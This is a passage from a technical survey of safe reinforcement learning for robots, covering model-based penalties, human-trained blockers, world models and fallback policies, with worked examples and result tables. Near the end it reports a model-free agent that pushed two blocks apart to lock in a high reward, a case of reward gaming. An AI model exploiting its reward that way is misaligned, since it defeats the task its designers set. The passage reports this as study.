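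Agents rarely know D or K, so ROSARL estimates the penalty from the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has encountered. The estimate starts at zero and, in a random environment, grows as the agent accidentally enters unsafe states. Starting with a very large penalty instead can slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found this in a small grid with lava and a 25% chance of a random move, where small penalties led to more failures.

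SMBPO's formula does not require a model. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) uses the formula in an agent that has a safety critic instead of a model, and reduces positive rewards as the critic's estimate of risk rises. In seven simulated robot tasks, the paper reports that this agent had considerably fewer violations than six other model-free methods, with similar or higher returns. However, the critic has to learn from violations the agent has already had.

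### A guarantee for an imperfect model

The derivation so far assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action does. To allow for error, Thomas and colleagues consider a model that predicts a set of possible next states. They call the model calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. The agent then learns from the worst state in the set:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ min max Q(s′, a′)

The minimum is over the predicted next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available in each. Once the agent is in an unsafe state, r is −C.

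Suppose C is 0.2 and γ is 0.99, so an unsafe state has a value of −20. The model predicts that one action could lead to either a clear path with a value of 50 or a collision. If the action earns a reward of 1, its pessimistic value is 1 + 0.99 × (−20) = −18.8, no matter how high the clear path's value is.

Repeating this update converges to a unique set of values, and if the model is calibrated, none of them is higher than the true value. The safety theorem follows from this bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, the choice of C ensures that every unsafe action has a true value below 0, so its pessimistic value is also below 0. If any action in a state has a pessimistic value of 0 or more, that action is safe, and so is the action with the highest pessimistic value. For other reward ranges, the threshold is r_min / (1 − γ) instead of 0.

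The theorem guarantees nothing in a state where no action reaches the threshold. This is likely to happen far from the agent's experience, where a calibrated model has to predict a wide range of next states, at least one of them probably bad. Thomas and colleagues think it plausible that a suitable action exists in states the agent has already stored. A separate problem is that a learned model may never be calibrated in this strict sense.

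### Training on predicted accidents

The practical version of SMBPO works as follows:

1. The agent takes random actions to collect its first data.
2. It runs an episode with its current policy and stores the real transitions.
3. It retrains an ensemble, a group of networks that each predict the next state and reward as an average and a spread. The networks learn from the same data, but they start with different random weights and process the data in different orders, so their predictions differ.
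4. It recalculates C from the smallest and largest rewards so far.
5. It picks stored real states and runs a ten-step rollout from each, using its current policy. A randomly chosen network from the ensemble makes each prediction.
6. It trains its Q-function and policy on batches of 256 transitions, of which 10% are real and the rest predicted.

Suppose a delivery robot once stopped a metre from the stairs. Replaying that memory would only let it train on the harmless stop. With a learned model, the robot can also run hundreds of rollouts from the stored position, some of which end in a predicted fall. It then trains on those falls as if they had happened.

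Ideally, the rollouts are longer than H*, which the designer doesn't know. Thomas and colleagues tried five and ten steps and found that ten worked slightly better. Ten steps would not cover all 30 steps leading up to the car's collision. The Q-function can partly make up for this, because it may have already learned from other rollouts to give a low value to the dangerous position where a rollout ends. This works only if some stored states are close enough to the collision for rollouts that start from them to reach it.

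The tested algorithm also differs from the proof by training on the average result across the ensemble instead of the worst, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. In the example with two predictions, the average value of the action is 1 + 0.99 × 15, or about 16. The agent would prefer it to an action that both networks predict is safe and worth 10, even though one network predicts that the first action leads to a crash. Thomas and colleagues report that averaging worked better, probably because the minimum was too conservative and hindered exploration.

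Later research has found a similar conflict between caution and learning speed. In *COP-Q* (2026), conservative value estimates made simulated walking robots learn slowly. Applying caution only to a combined score for reward and safety let two of the robots learn quickly, but it led to more falls than the paper's own method, which corrects excessive caution as the robot learns. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does use the worst case, drawing several plausible models and keeping only policies whose predicted cost stays below the limit, with a margin, in every one. The agent must start from policies known to be safe and expand from there, so it may never find a better safe policy if every route to it passes through policies it can't yet confirm are safe.

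### Results on four simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The robots received reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort. An episode ended when the robot committed a violation, which meant falling or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The standard hopper, ant and humanoid tasks give a bonus for every step without a fall. The researchers removed this bonus because it would have built the safety goal into the reward.

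SMBPO and six rival methods were each run five times. Four of the rivals were model-free safety methods, including Recovery RL and SQRL. The other two were versions of MBPO, the model-based algorithm that SMBPO builds on, with no added penalty, and one of them had the bonus restored.

SMBPO earned returns similar to or higher than those of the model-free methods, with "a fraction of the violations". Thomas and colleagues plot the violations as curves without tabulating the counts, so they give no exact ratio. MBPO learned from its experience about as efficiently as SMBPO but had more violations, which suggests that the penalty, and not just the model, helps to reduce them. When the researchers fixed the penalty C at higher values by hand, violations fell substantially further, but the agent collected reward more slowly.

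Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, ran SMBPO again on the same four robots, three times each. SMBPO again reached high returns with few violations, far ahead of two model-free methods, but their own model-free method did about as well overall. Their method trains a classifier to recognise actions that come before a violation, subtracts the predicted risk from the reward, and stops an episode when the risk exceeds 90%. It was better than SMBPO on the hopper and humanoid and slightly worse on the ant and cheetah, where it needed more examples of unsafe states at the start. An agent can therefore reduce violations on these tasks without a dynamics model. A dynamics model should help most early in training, before the agent has many accidents to learn from.

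SMBPO reduces violations during training but still has accidents early on, because it starts with random actions and no useful model. A hopper that moves at random will soon fall over. Those falls also give the model data on what happens when a robot loses its balance, which it might predict badly if it were trained only on upright walking.

An agent can avoid an unguided start by training its model first. *CAPSULE* (2026) trains its ensemble on previously recorded data. Averaged over five runs of a million steps, it then had fewer violations on the hopper than any method it was compared with. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) reports no violations during training on its test tasks. The comparison methods had many, although they began with either a safe policy or 40,000 recorded steps, some from unsafe episodes.

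### Checking each action before taking it

SMBPO uses its model only during training. The finished policy is an ordinary network that responds to each state immediately. The alternative is model predictive control, in which the agent simulates many sequences of actions at every step and carries out only the first action of the best one.

Planning uses new information sooner than a trained policy does. If the model learns that the floor is slippery, the next plan can take that into account, whereas the policy has to be retrained. But Thomas and colleagues point out that planning may be too slow for a robot that has to react in real time, and that a planner with a short horizon ignores rewards beyond it. Their own method moves the computation into training, where a single run took up to 72 hours on one graphics processor.

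*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combines a trained policy with a planner that takes over only in danger. Its method, MBHI, also handles hazards that are easier for a person to recognise than to define. Like Saunders and colleagues' Atari agents, it uses a Blocker trained on a person's judgements; MBHI's Blocker is an ensemble of four networks. Before each action, MBHI runs the current policy forward in the learned dynamics models and finds the highest probability of catastrophe along the predicted path. If this exceeds a threshold of 96% or 99%, depending on the task, the planner searches for an alternative ten-step plan and the agent takes the first action in that plan.

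The Atari Blocker checked only the next action, which is too late when an agent needs several steps to stop. Xu and colleagues tested this with a puck that had to reach a target without touching a barrier. One version could stop in a single step. The other had a top speed of 0.025 units per step and could slow down by only 0.002 per step, so stopping from top speed took about 13 steps and 0.16 units. Blocking without look-ahead protected the first puck but not the second. MBHI, which looked one step ahead for the first puck and ten for the second, had almost no catastrophes with either.

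The puck takes 13 steps to stop, but looking ten steps ahead was enough because MBHI predicts what happens if the policy continues. At full speed, the puck covers 0.25 units in ten steps, so its predicted path reaches the barrier while the puck still has room to brake. Once the look-ahead was long enough, extending it helped little and used more computing time.

In the other three tasks, a robot arm had to avoid a bar, one ant had to stay between barriers, and another ant had to get past an obstacle. Xu and colleagues report that MBHI again effectively prevented catastrophes over five runs of each task, though they show the totals only as curves. A standard model-based agent kept having catastrophes even after its performance had levelled off, which they attribute to forgetting. To counter forgetting, MBHI stores safe and unsafe transitions separately and samples equally from both. In the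 obstacle task, PPO had few catastrophes at first only because it hadn't learned to walk as far as the obstacle.

MBHI also needs labelled examples and a dynamics model before it can protect the agent. Labelling took about three hours for each of the puck and arm tasks and five for the ant tasks, at a tenth of a second per label. To collect enough catastrophes in that time, the researchers hid the penalty from the agent and sometimes started the agent beside the obstacle. Training then began with 100,000 random steps, which went unchecked because there was no dynamics model yet. The designer also has to choose a suitable look-ahead for each task, and Xu and colleagues found the Blocker sensitive to its settings.

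An earlier system with a similar design gives exact counts. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, used a learned model to plan the agent's early episodes and then trained a model-free policy on the successful ones. A person blocked unsafe actions for up to 1,000 steps, after which a trained Blocker took over. These are the catastrophes during training in two small grid worlds:

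| Method | Grid with fire | Island with water |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free with Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Model-based start | 49 | 100 |
| Model-based start with Blocker | 7 | 22 |

On the island, the Blocker prevented most catastrophes with the model but few without it. This may be partly because the planner produced better training data. After 1,000 labelled steps, a Blocker trained on the planner's behaviour agreed with the person 89% of the time and missed no unsafe actions in the test. One trained on the model-free agent's behaviour agreed 78% of the time and missed 4% of unsafe actions.

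*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) uses one learned model both to plan and to train a policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) predicts whether a backup policy could still rescue the agent. A state is recoverable if the backup policy has a high probability of bringing the system, within a fixed number of steps, into a region where it can remain safe. For the car, the backup policy could be full braking. When the agent proposes to accelerate, the model predicts where the car would stop if it accelerated for one step and then braked fully. The agent may accelerate only if the car would stop short of the pedestrian.

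## World models that imagine hazards from camera images

Most dynamics models described so far work with positions, speeds and joint angles, so a designer can specify which predicted states count as a collision. A robot with a camera receives a grid of pixels instead, and no simple rule can identify the images in which it is about to fall. A world model compresses each image into a shorter internal description and predicts how that description will change. It also has to learn from examples which descriptions indicate harm.

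### From an image to a prediction

The best-known world models belong to Dreamer, a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, used the same kind of model in a safe agent called LAMBDA. An encoder combines the newest image o with the previous internal state and action to estimate the current internal state s. A predictor estimates the next internal state from the current one and an action a, without any image:

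encoder: sₜ ~ q(sₜ | oₜ, aₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)

predictor: sₜ₊₁ ~ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The symbol ~ means that each network gives a range of possible states and the agent draws one from it. Other networks estimate the reward and cost of each internal state.

LAMBDA's images have 64 by 64 colour pixels, or 12,288 numbers each. A single image often does not show the hazard. If the delivery robot passes the stairs and turns towards the lift, the stairs are no longer in the picture. The internal state can still contain information about them because each state depends on the one before.

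The cost network learns from costs the robot has incurred. A robot that has never fallen has no examples of the cost of falling, so its rollouts may continue past the edge of the stairs with no predicted harm. As and colleagues suggest giving the model the link between states and costs in advance, as Thomas and colleagues did with their unsafe states. The agent might then learn to meet its cost limit without any real violations. How to build such knowledge into a world model remained an open question.

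### One training cycle

LAMBDA starts with data from random actions or from an existing set of recordings. It then repeats the following cycle:

1. The robot runs a real episode. At each step the encoder updates the internal state from the new image, the policy picks an action, and the agent stores the image, action, reward and cost.
2. The agent draws a batch of stored sequences at random and trains the world model on them.
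3. The encoder converts those sequences into internal states. From every one of these states, the predictor runs the current policy forward for a fixed number of steps. Researchers call these rollouts imagined because they involve no real movement.
4. Two critics, one for reward and one for cost, estimate what would follow after the end of each rollout.
5. Training adjusts the policy to raise the predicted reward and keep the predicted cost within its limit.

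The agent goes through steps 2 to 5 about 100 times before the next real episode. Every part of the model is differentiable, so in step 5 the agent can calculate how a slight change in steering now would alter the predicted cost several steps later. As and colleagues count 12 million imagined steps per 1,000-step episode, or about 12,000 for each real step. A million real steps would take the simplest of their robots about half an hour, while the computation takes about 18 hours.

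Imagined rollouts start from stored experience, so they have the same gaps. If falls make up a tiny share of the buffer, few rollouts start near the stairs, and the cost network trains on few examples of a fall.

### Learning the penalty from predicted accidents

LAMBDA solves the constrained problem with a form of the Lagrangian method. After each policy update, it changes the price of cost, λ, by the rule

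λ ← max(0, λ + μ(J_c − d))

Here J_c is the predicted cost of the policy, d is the limit, and μ is a step size that never decreases. An extra penalty, (μ/2)(J_c − d)², grows as the predicted cost rises further above the limit.

Suppose the limit is 25, the model predicts a cost of 40, and μ is 0.01. Each update then raises λ by 0.15, so if the predicted cost stayed at 40, 100 updates would raise λ by 15 without another real accident. On the wet landing, by contrast, an algorithm that measured only real falls needed about fifty of them to find the right penalty.

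The same rule can lower the penalty when it should raise it. If the model predicts a cost of 10 for a policy that actually incurs 40, λ falls and the policy becomes riskier. The error lasts at least until the robot runs another real episode and the model learns from it.

### Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

To limit this kind of error, LAMBDA uses several plausible versions of its world model. It obtains them with SWAG, which estimates a range of likely network weights from the values the weights take during training. This needs less memory and computation than training a separate network for each version. From each starting state, the agent runs rollouts in several versions, then trains on the highest predicted reward and, separately, the highest predicted cost.

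For example, five versions might predict costs of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 40 for the same policy. The average, 18, is below a limit of 25, but LAMBDA uses the highest prediction, 40, and pushes the policy to be more careful. Optimism about reward encourages exploration. If one version predicts that an unexplored corridor leads quickly to the goal, the agent has a reason to try it, provided no version predicts too much cost there.

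Taking the worst of five predictions still leaves some risk. Even if the spread of the predictions matched the model's uncertainty exactly, the true cost would be higher than all five about one time in six. If the spread were too narrow, this would happen more often.

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box without hitting other objects. They trained it for one million steps on three of the tasks and two million on the others, with five runs of each. The cost limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot could be in contact with an obstacle for 25 steps of every episode without exceeding the limit.

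LAMBDA was the only method in the comparison whose finished policy met the limit in all six tasks. However, it never learned to push the box to its target, so staying within the limit on that task is less impressive. Combining pessimism and optimism also gave safer and better policies than averaging the versions. In contrast, Thomas and colleagues had found that training SMBPO on the worst prediction hindered exploration. The results may differ because LAMBDA's optimism about reward offsets some of its caution.

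LAMBDA was much less impressive during training, when its average safety cost per step was similar to that of the model-free methods, but it needed fewer steps. The model-free methods normally train for 10 million steps on these tasks, and for 100 million on the one with a four-legged robot. If their cost rates held over runs of that length, LAMBDA accumulated between a fiftieth and a fifth of their total cost, depending on the task. Safety during learning is still a notable open problem, according to As and colleagues, who did not test LAMBDA on a physical robot.

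### Planning with the world model

LAMBDA's trained policy responds to each state without looking ahead. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added Lagrangian methods to planning with a Dreamer model. The agent samples many sequences of actions, predicts the reward and cost of each, and discards those whose predicted cost is over a limit. It then samples new sequences similar to the best remaining ones, and repeats this process a few times before it acts. A policy trained in the background supplies some of the sequences.

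Huang and colleagues report that SafeDreamer reaches nearly zero cost on various tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, both from images alone and from simpler sensor readings. But an agent can commit a great many violations before it reaches such a result, as the tests in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* show. That paper introduced SPOWL, a method intended to cope better with errors in the world model, and compared it with SafeDreamer. All the agents tested received distance and body-sensor readings instead of images, so the results may not carry over to SafeDreamer's camera-based version.

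The SPOWL paper reports that a fixed cost limit for plans is hard to set. If the planner adds up the predicted cost of only the next three steps, a limit of 1 allows about one violation every three steps, or roughly 70 in 200 steps. If it includes a long-term estimate, nearly every plan exceeds the limit early in training, because the policy that takes over after the plan is still unsafe. The agent then explores very little and learns slowly.

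SPOWL instead compares plans with its current policy. It runs the policy in the world model several times and averages the predicted reward and cost. A plan qualifies only if its predicted reward is at least the average and its predicted cost is no higher than the average. Before acting, SPOWL also compares the plan's first action with the action the policy would choose, and takes the planned action only if its predicted reward is at least as high and its predicted cost is no higher. More than 60% of the actions came from plans.

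This helps when errors in the model make a plan look worse than the policy, because the agent can then ignore the plan. However, both comparisons rely on the same learned estimates, so if the networks underestimate a hazard on the planned route, the plan passes both checks. SPOWL averages its five long-term cost estimates because using the lowest led to dangerous violations and using the highest made the agent too pessimistic to perform well.

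The table gives results after five million real steps in simulation. Final cost is the trained agent's cost per episode, and training cost is the average cost per 1,000 steps over the whole run.

| Task | Return, SPOWL | Return, SafeDreamer | Final cost, SPOWL | Final cost, SafeDreamer | Training cost, SPOWL | Training cost, SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goal | 26.9 | 12.0 | 1.5 | 10.3 | 13.3 | 16.0 |
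| Same, with more hazards | 13.7 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 28.0 | 22.1 |
| Point robot, push box | 18.7 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 10.0 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 26.9 | 15.9 |
| Car, reach goal | 31.3 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 11.3 | 12.7 |
| Four-legged "Doggo", reach goal | 19.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 28.6 | 26.0 |
| Ant, reach goal | 38.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 27.5 | 21.8 |

On the first task, SPOWL reached a final cost of 1.5 after accumulating a total cost of about 66,500 during training. With the Doggo robot, it reached 0.3 after accumulating about 143,000. A robot that stays in a hazard zone for ten steps incurs a cost of 10, so these figures are not counts of separate accidents.

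SPOWL's safety cost during training was 57% to 83% lower than that of TD-MPC2, the planning method it builds on, which ignores safety. SafeDreamer had a lower training cost than SPOWL on five of the seven tasks, but it earned almost no reward on three of those five. SafeDreamer's result on the ant task is weak evidence about safety, because the method needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the ant's can end sooner. SPOWL's developers acknowledge that violations may occur early in training, and they did not test it on hardware.

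### Exploring within a safe set

An agent can avoid most of this early cost by starting with a safe policy and changing its behaviour only where it can predict the consequences. ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) first explores to gather information, ignoring the task reward. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) groups it with methods that expand the set of policies known to be safe and then look for the best policy in that set.

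A policy belongs to the safe set if it meets the cost limit under every model that still fits the data. At first, many models fit, so few policies qualify. The agent therefore chooses the safe behaviour from which it will learn most about where the models disagree. For example, a robot that is unsure how slippery a floor is could walk slowly on a wet patch far from the stairs. If the patch gives good grip, the robot can rule out the models in which walking near the stairs ends in a fall.

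ActSafe guarantees safety during exploration and the quality of the final policy, but Wendl and colleagues point out that the agent may do its task very badly while it gathers information. Safety depends on the agent's starting knowledge. If no policy is safe under all the plausible models, the agent has nothing it can try. If the real world behaves differently from all of these models, a policy in the safe set may cause an accident.

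### Falling back on a prior policy

SOOPER, the method that Wendl and colleagues propose, learns the task and expands its safe set at the same time. It starts with a cautious prior policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. At each step, the agent's new policy proposes an action, and the agent takes it only if

cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

Here γ is the discount rate, t is the number of steps so far, and d is the cost budget. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. The estimate adds a penalty for the model's epistemic uncertainty at every predicted step. If the total reaches the budget, the agent follows the prior policy instead.

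Suppose costs are not discounted and a robot has used 4 of its cost budget of 10. The model predicts a further cost of 3 if the robot takes the proposed step and then hands control to the prior policy, and the uncertainty penalty adds 2. The total is 9, so the robot takes the step. At the next corner, the model's prediction is less certain and the penalty rises to 4. The total is now 11, so the prior policy takes control while it can still finish within the budget.

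Inside the world model, the new policy can try unsafe behaviour. Each imagined rollout ends when the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely earn more reward. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, which produces the data needed to expand the safe set. Without the early endings, safety costs stayed high on two test tasks.

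The safety theorem states that, with a chosen high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. This limits an average, so a budget above zero still permits violations. Wendl and colleagues leave to future research a guarantee that the agent will avoid particular states. The theorem also assumes that the agent can restart after each episode.

The most important assumption is about the prior policy, which must stay within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. From every state, its cost must also be no higher than that of the best permitted policy. SOOPER hands control to the prior whenever the new policy looks too risky, so an unsafe prior leaves the agent with no safe fallback. For example, a prior trained only on dry floors might walk the robot along the wet edge of the stairs.

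The uncertainty must also be calibrated, meaning that the range of plausible models contains the real dynamics with high probability. SOOPER estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks. If they agree on a wrong prediction, the penalty is close to zero and Q is too low. The robot may then keep following its new policy until the prior can no longer keep it safe.

The size of the uncertainty penalty matters too. The proof multiplies the uncertainty by

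C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/σ

where C is at least the largest possible cost per step, n is the number of values that describe the state, β sets how wide the range of plausible models is, and σ measures the random noise in the environment. If C and β are 1, γ is 0.99, n is 4 and σ is 0.1, the multiplier is 2,970. An uncertainty of only 0.01 would then add almost 30 to the predicted cost at a single step, which is more than LAMBDA's limit for a whole episode. An agent with such a large penalty would rarely leave its prior policy. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues also varied the multiplier, and higher values kept the agent within its budget more reliably.

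The theorem also assumes that the dynamics, rewards and costs change gradually from one state to the next, at rates with known upper bounds, and that the noise follows a normal distribution. A staircase breaks the first assumption, because moving one centimetre past the edge can cause a fall. The Safety Gym tasks in the experiments break it too, because the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the border of a hazard zone. Wendl and colleagues also added random disturbances of up to a quarter of the maximum command to the agent's actions, and SOOPER still met its limits. These results suggest that the method can work even where the proof doesn't apply.

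### Tests of SOOPER

Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulators whose physics differed from the test environment's, such as in pole length or motor strength. They then continued training in the test environment on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout training on all five. The researchers report the highest average cost at any point in training, which is a stricter test than the cost of the finished policy, but not the total number of violations.

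Only one of their tasks used images. A cart had to swing a pole upright without leaving a permitted stretch of track, and the agent received three greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels at a time. An encoder trained beforehand in the altered simulation compressed the images, and SOOPER learned its dynamics model from the compressed versions. SOOPER also met the limit on this task and came close to the best possible performance. The scene is much simpler than a building with stairs and people.

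In the hardware test, a remote-controlled car had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal, making 60 control decisions per second. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. A motion-capture system supplied the car's position, so the test did not involve learning hazards from images. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counted little toward the limit.

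A prior policy can also come from recorded data, but someone has to collect that data first, and SOOPER's safety record starts only afterward. For a second set of runs with the physical car, Wendl and colleagues recorded 25,000 transitions, about ten minutes of driving, while the simulator-trained policy controlled the car. For one Safety Gym task, they used two million recorded transitions, twice as many real steps as LAMBDA needed to learn the same task from images.

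In another test, the robot had to reach a goal half the usual size. A backup policy that only braked kept the robot within its limit, but the robot learned more slowly than it did with a prior policy trained on the larger goal. Agents that learned the new task from scratch didn't succeed within 200 episodes, even with a safe fallback. The prior policy therefore both protects the agent and gives it a rough way to do the task.

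### Practice inside a video predictor

Newer robot systems often use vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into movements. *SafeDojo* (2026) has such a model practice inside a video predictor. The robot model has 7 billion parameters and the video predictor has 14 billion.

The robot model generates 16 different attempts at the task from one starting image. It outputs movements in groups of eight, and the video predictor generates the eight frames that would follow. One network classifies each frame by whether the task has succeeded. A second, called the safety head, uses the predictor's internal state and the proposed movements to estimate the probability of hitting an obstacle at each of the eight steps.

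The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. Suppose an attempt of 240 steps has a 90% chance of contact at each of 16 steps and no risk at the others. The average risk over all the steps is only 6%, but SafeDojo gives the attempt a cost of 0.9. Training then compares the 16 attempts and makes the better ones more likely. A Lagrange multiplier rises whenever their average cost is above 0.2. If all 16 attempts have the same cost, the comparison cannot show which one is safer.

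The safety head still needs examples of collisions. For each of four groups of tasks, the researchers used 1,500 recorded attempts from a simulator, half of which included a collision. Practice in the video predictor required no further examples. SafeVLA, an earlier method that learns by trial and error in the simulator, made 4,282 unsafe attempts while training one version of its policy. To adapt SafeDojo to physical robots, the researchers added only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

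The method was tested on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects around an obstacle, and on five tasks with physical Franka arms. The table compares it with four other methods. Among these, OpenVLA-OFT learned only from safe demonstrations, AEGIS filters out unsafe movements as the robot acts, and WMPO practises in a world model without a safety constraint. Safe success means completing the task without touching the obstacle. The figures for collision-free episodes are averages of the published results for 16 tasks.

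| Method | Simulated: task success | Simulated: safe success | Simulated: no collision | Physical: task success | Physical: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% | 20% | 10% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% | 18% | 16% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% | 40% | 36% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 64.4% | 52% | 18% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% | 76% | 70% |

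SafeDojo had the highest rate of safe success, but its lead over SafeVLA in simulation came mostly from completing more tasks. It avoided collisions only slightly more often than SafeVLA. The comparison with WMPO shows more clearly what the safety constraint may add, because both methods practise in a world model. Collisions occurred in about 36% of WMPO's episodes and 27% of SafeDojo's. When the researchers moved the obstacles to places not in the training data, SafeDojo and SafeVLA had almost the same rate of safe success (49.6% and 49.5%), and SafeVLA had slightly fewer collisions.

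The results on physical robots are more striking but based on only ten trials per task. SafeDojo completed 38 of 50 trials, 35 of them without touching the obstacle, while SafeVLA completed 18 without touching it. The published figures don't show how many of SafeDojo's 12 failed trials included a collision. Neither the figures nor the safety head distinguishes a light touch from a hard impact.

On recordings not used in training, when given one step with contact and one without, the safety head ranked the step with contact as riskier 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. But collisions could still be common when the predicted cost was low. On one simulated task, the average predicted cost after training was 0.101, about half the limit of 0.2, yet 28% of test episodes included a collision. The two numbers measure different things, and the researchers caution that meeting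 the limit inside the model doesn't establish that the robot will meet its safety constraint in use.

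## Rehearsing hazards in simulators and hypothetical scenes

SafeDojo and similar agents practise in whatever situations their own attempts lead to. Designers can also create a hazard on purpose, somewhere it harms nobody, so that the agent can first encounter it and learn to avoid it there. The lesson helps only if it also applies to the real hazard.

### Labelling scenes that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method that invents scenes and asks a person to judge them. ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization) is for tasks where a person can recognise an unsafe state but nobody has written down a reward function or a list of hazards. It works as follows:

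1. The agent explores the environment and trains a generative model on the recordings. The model predicts where an episode might start and what each action would lead to, so it can also estimate how likely any sequence of states and actions is.
2. ReQueST uses this model to invent sequences that would be informative to label.
3. A person labels each step in them as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. An ensemble of classifiers trains on the labels and becomes the reward model.
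5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with the reward model. The agent then acts in the real environment, planning each move with the learned dynamics and rewards.

In step 2, each invented sequence τ maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the sequence's probability under the generative model and J(τ) measures how informative the sequence is. ReQueST uses four versions of J. The first favours sequences on which the classifiers disagree. The second favours high predicted reward, which exposes mistakes that an agent would otherwise exploit. The third favours low predicted reward, which shows the person many suspected hazards. The fourth favours sequences unlike those already labelled.

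A large λ keeps the scenes realistic. With λ at zero, ReQueST can generate a state that the agent has no known way to reach. For example, if a delivery robot has only driven near the lift, ReQueST could request feedback on a scene at the top of the stairs without sending the robot there.

The first step, collecting recordings, can still cause real accidents because Reddy and colleagues used random actions, which may lead to unsafe states. They argue that one set of recordings can serve many later tasks, and that safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace random exploration.

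In the main safety test of ReQueST, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. During training it started in the goal's corner, where it rarely met the trap, but during testing it started in the trap's corner. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two other methods, which collected labels only on states the agent had visited, learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

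Reddy and colleagues designed this task to require questions about unvisited places, so the size of the gap is little guide to other tasks. Asking about random positions on the map also worked, though more slowly, which suggests that the choice of questions mattered less here than the freedom to ask about any place. In a racing game with images, choosing informative scenes helped more, and strictly realistic scenes worked best. In every test, a program that knew the right answers replaced the person, so the labels contained no human mistakes.

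### Human labels in a 3D world

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tested ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). Their agent saw a simulated arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge was the unsafe event.

Twenty contractors explored for a total of 160 hours, with instructions to go everywhere without falling. Labelling took another ten hours. For each short clip from the learned model, a contractor drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to its minimum near the edge. The agent then planned by predicting the results of 128 random action sequences, each 100 steps long, and carrying out the first 50 steps of the best one.

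The agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for random movement. A standard model-free agent learned to eat all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times first. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by contractors' mistakes. If those figures hold in all the arenas, the contractors fell at least 45 times in each.

Rahtz and colleagues also removed all recordings that contained a fall, retrained the dynamics model and collected new labels, and the new agent was about as safe as the original. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to avoid an unsafe event that never appears in its data, because people can mark the approach to the edge as bad. A fear model, by contrast, needs accidents before it can label the states that led to them.

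Some hazards arise without visible warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the situation can change from safe to unsafe almost instantly. They suggest practising with plastic cups, in the hope that the dynamics model generalises to porcelain.

The remaining risk falls on whoever collects the recordings. With a real cliff, someone would have to steer a robot near the edge for many hours, and each mistake could destroy the robot. Recording people doing their usual work would add much less risk.

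The reduction in falls is also measured against an agent with no special safety method. That agent's penalty for a fall was only 1, the same size as the reward for an apple, because penalties of 5 and 10 stopped it from learning the task. A comparison with a danger buffer or a safety critic would be more informative. Rahtz and colleagues also chose some settings of the reward model by testing agents in the arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real application. They counted only the contractors' mistakes as training falls, so the count leaves out any falls during these tests.

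In a second version of the task, the distance between two blocks determined the agent's reward, and touching the blocks was unsafe. The model-free agent pushed them apart, which fixed its reward at a high level, and it no longer received any information about the apples. Its replay buffer could not correct the mistake because the stored reward for touching the blocks was high. The ReQueST agent, which learned its rewards from people, was the only one that could do the task, although it touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

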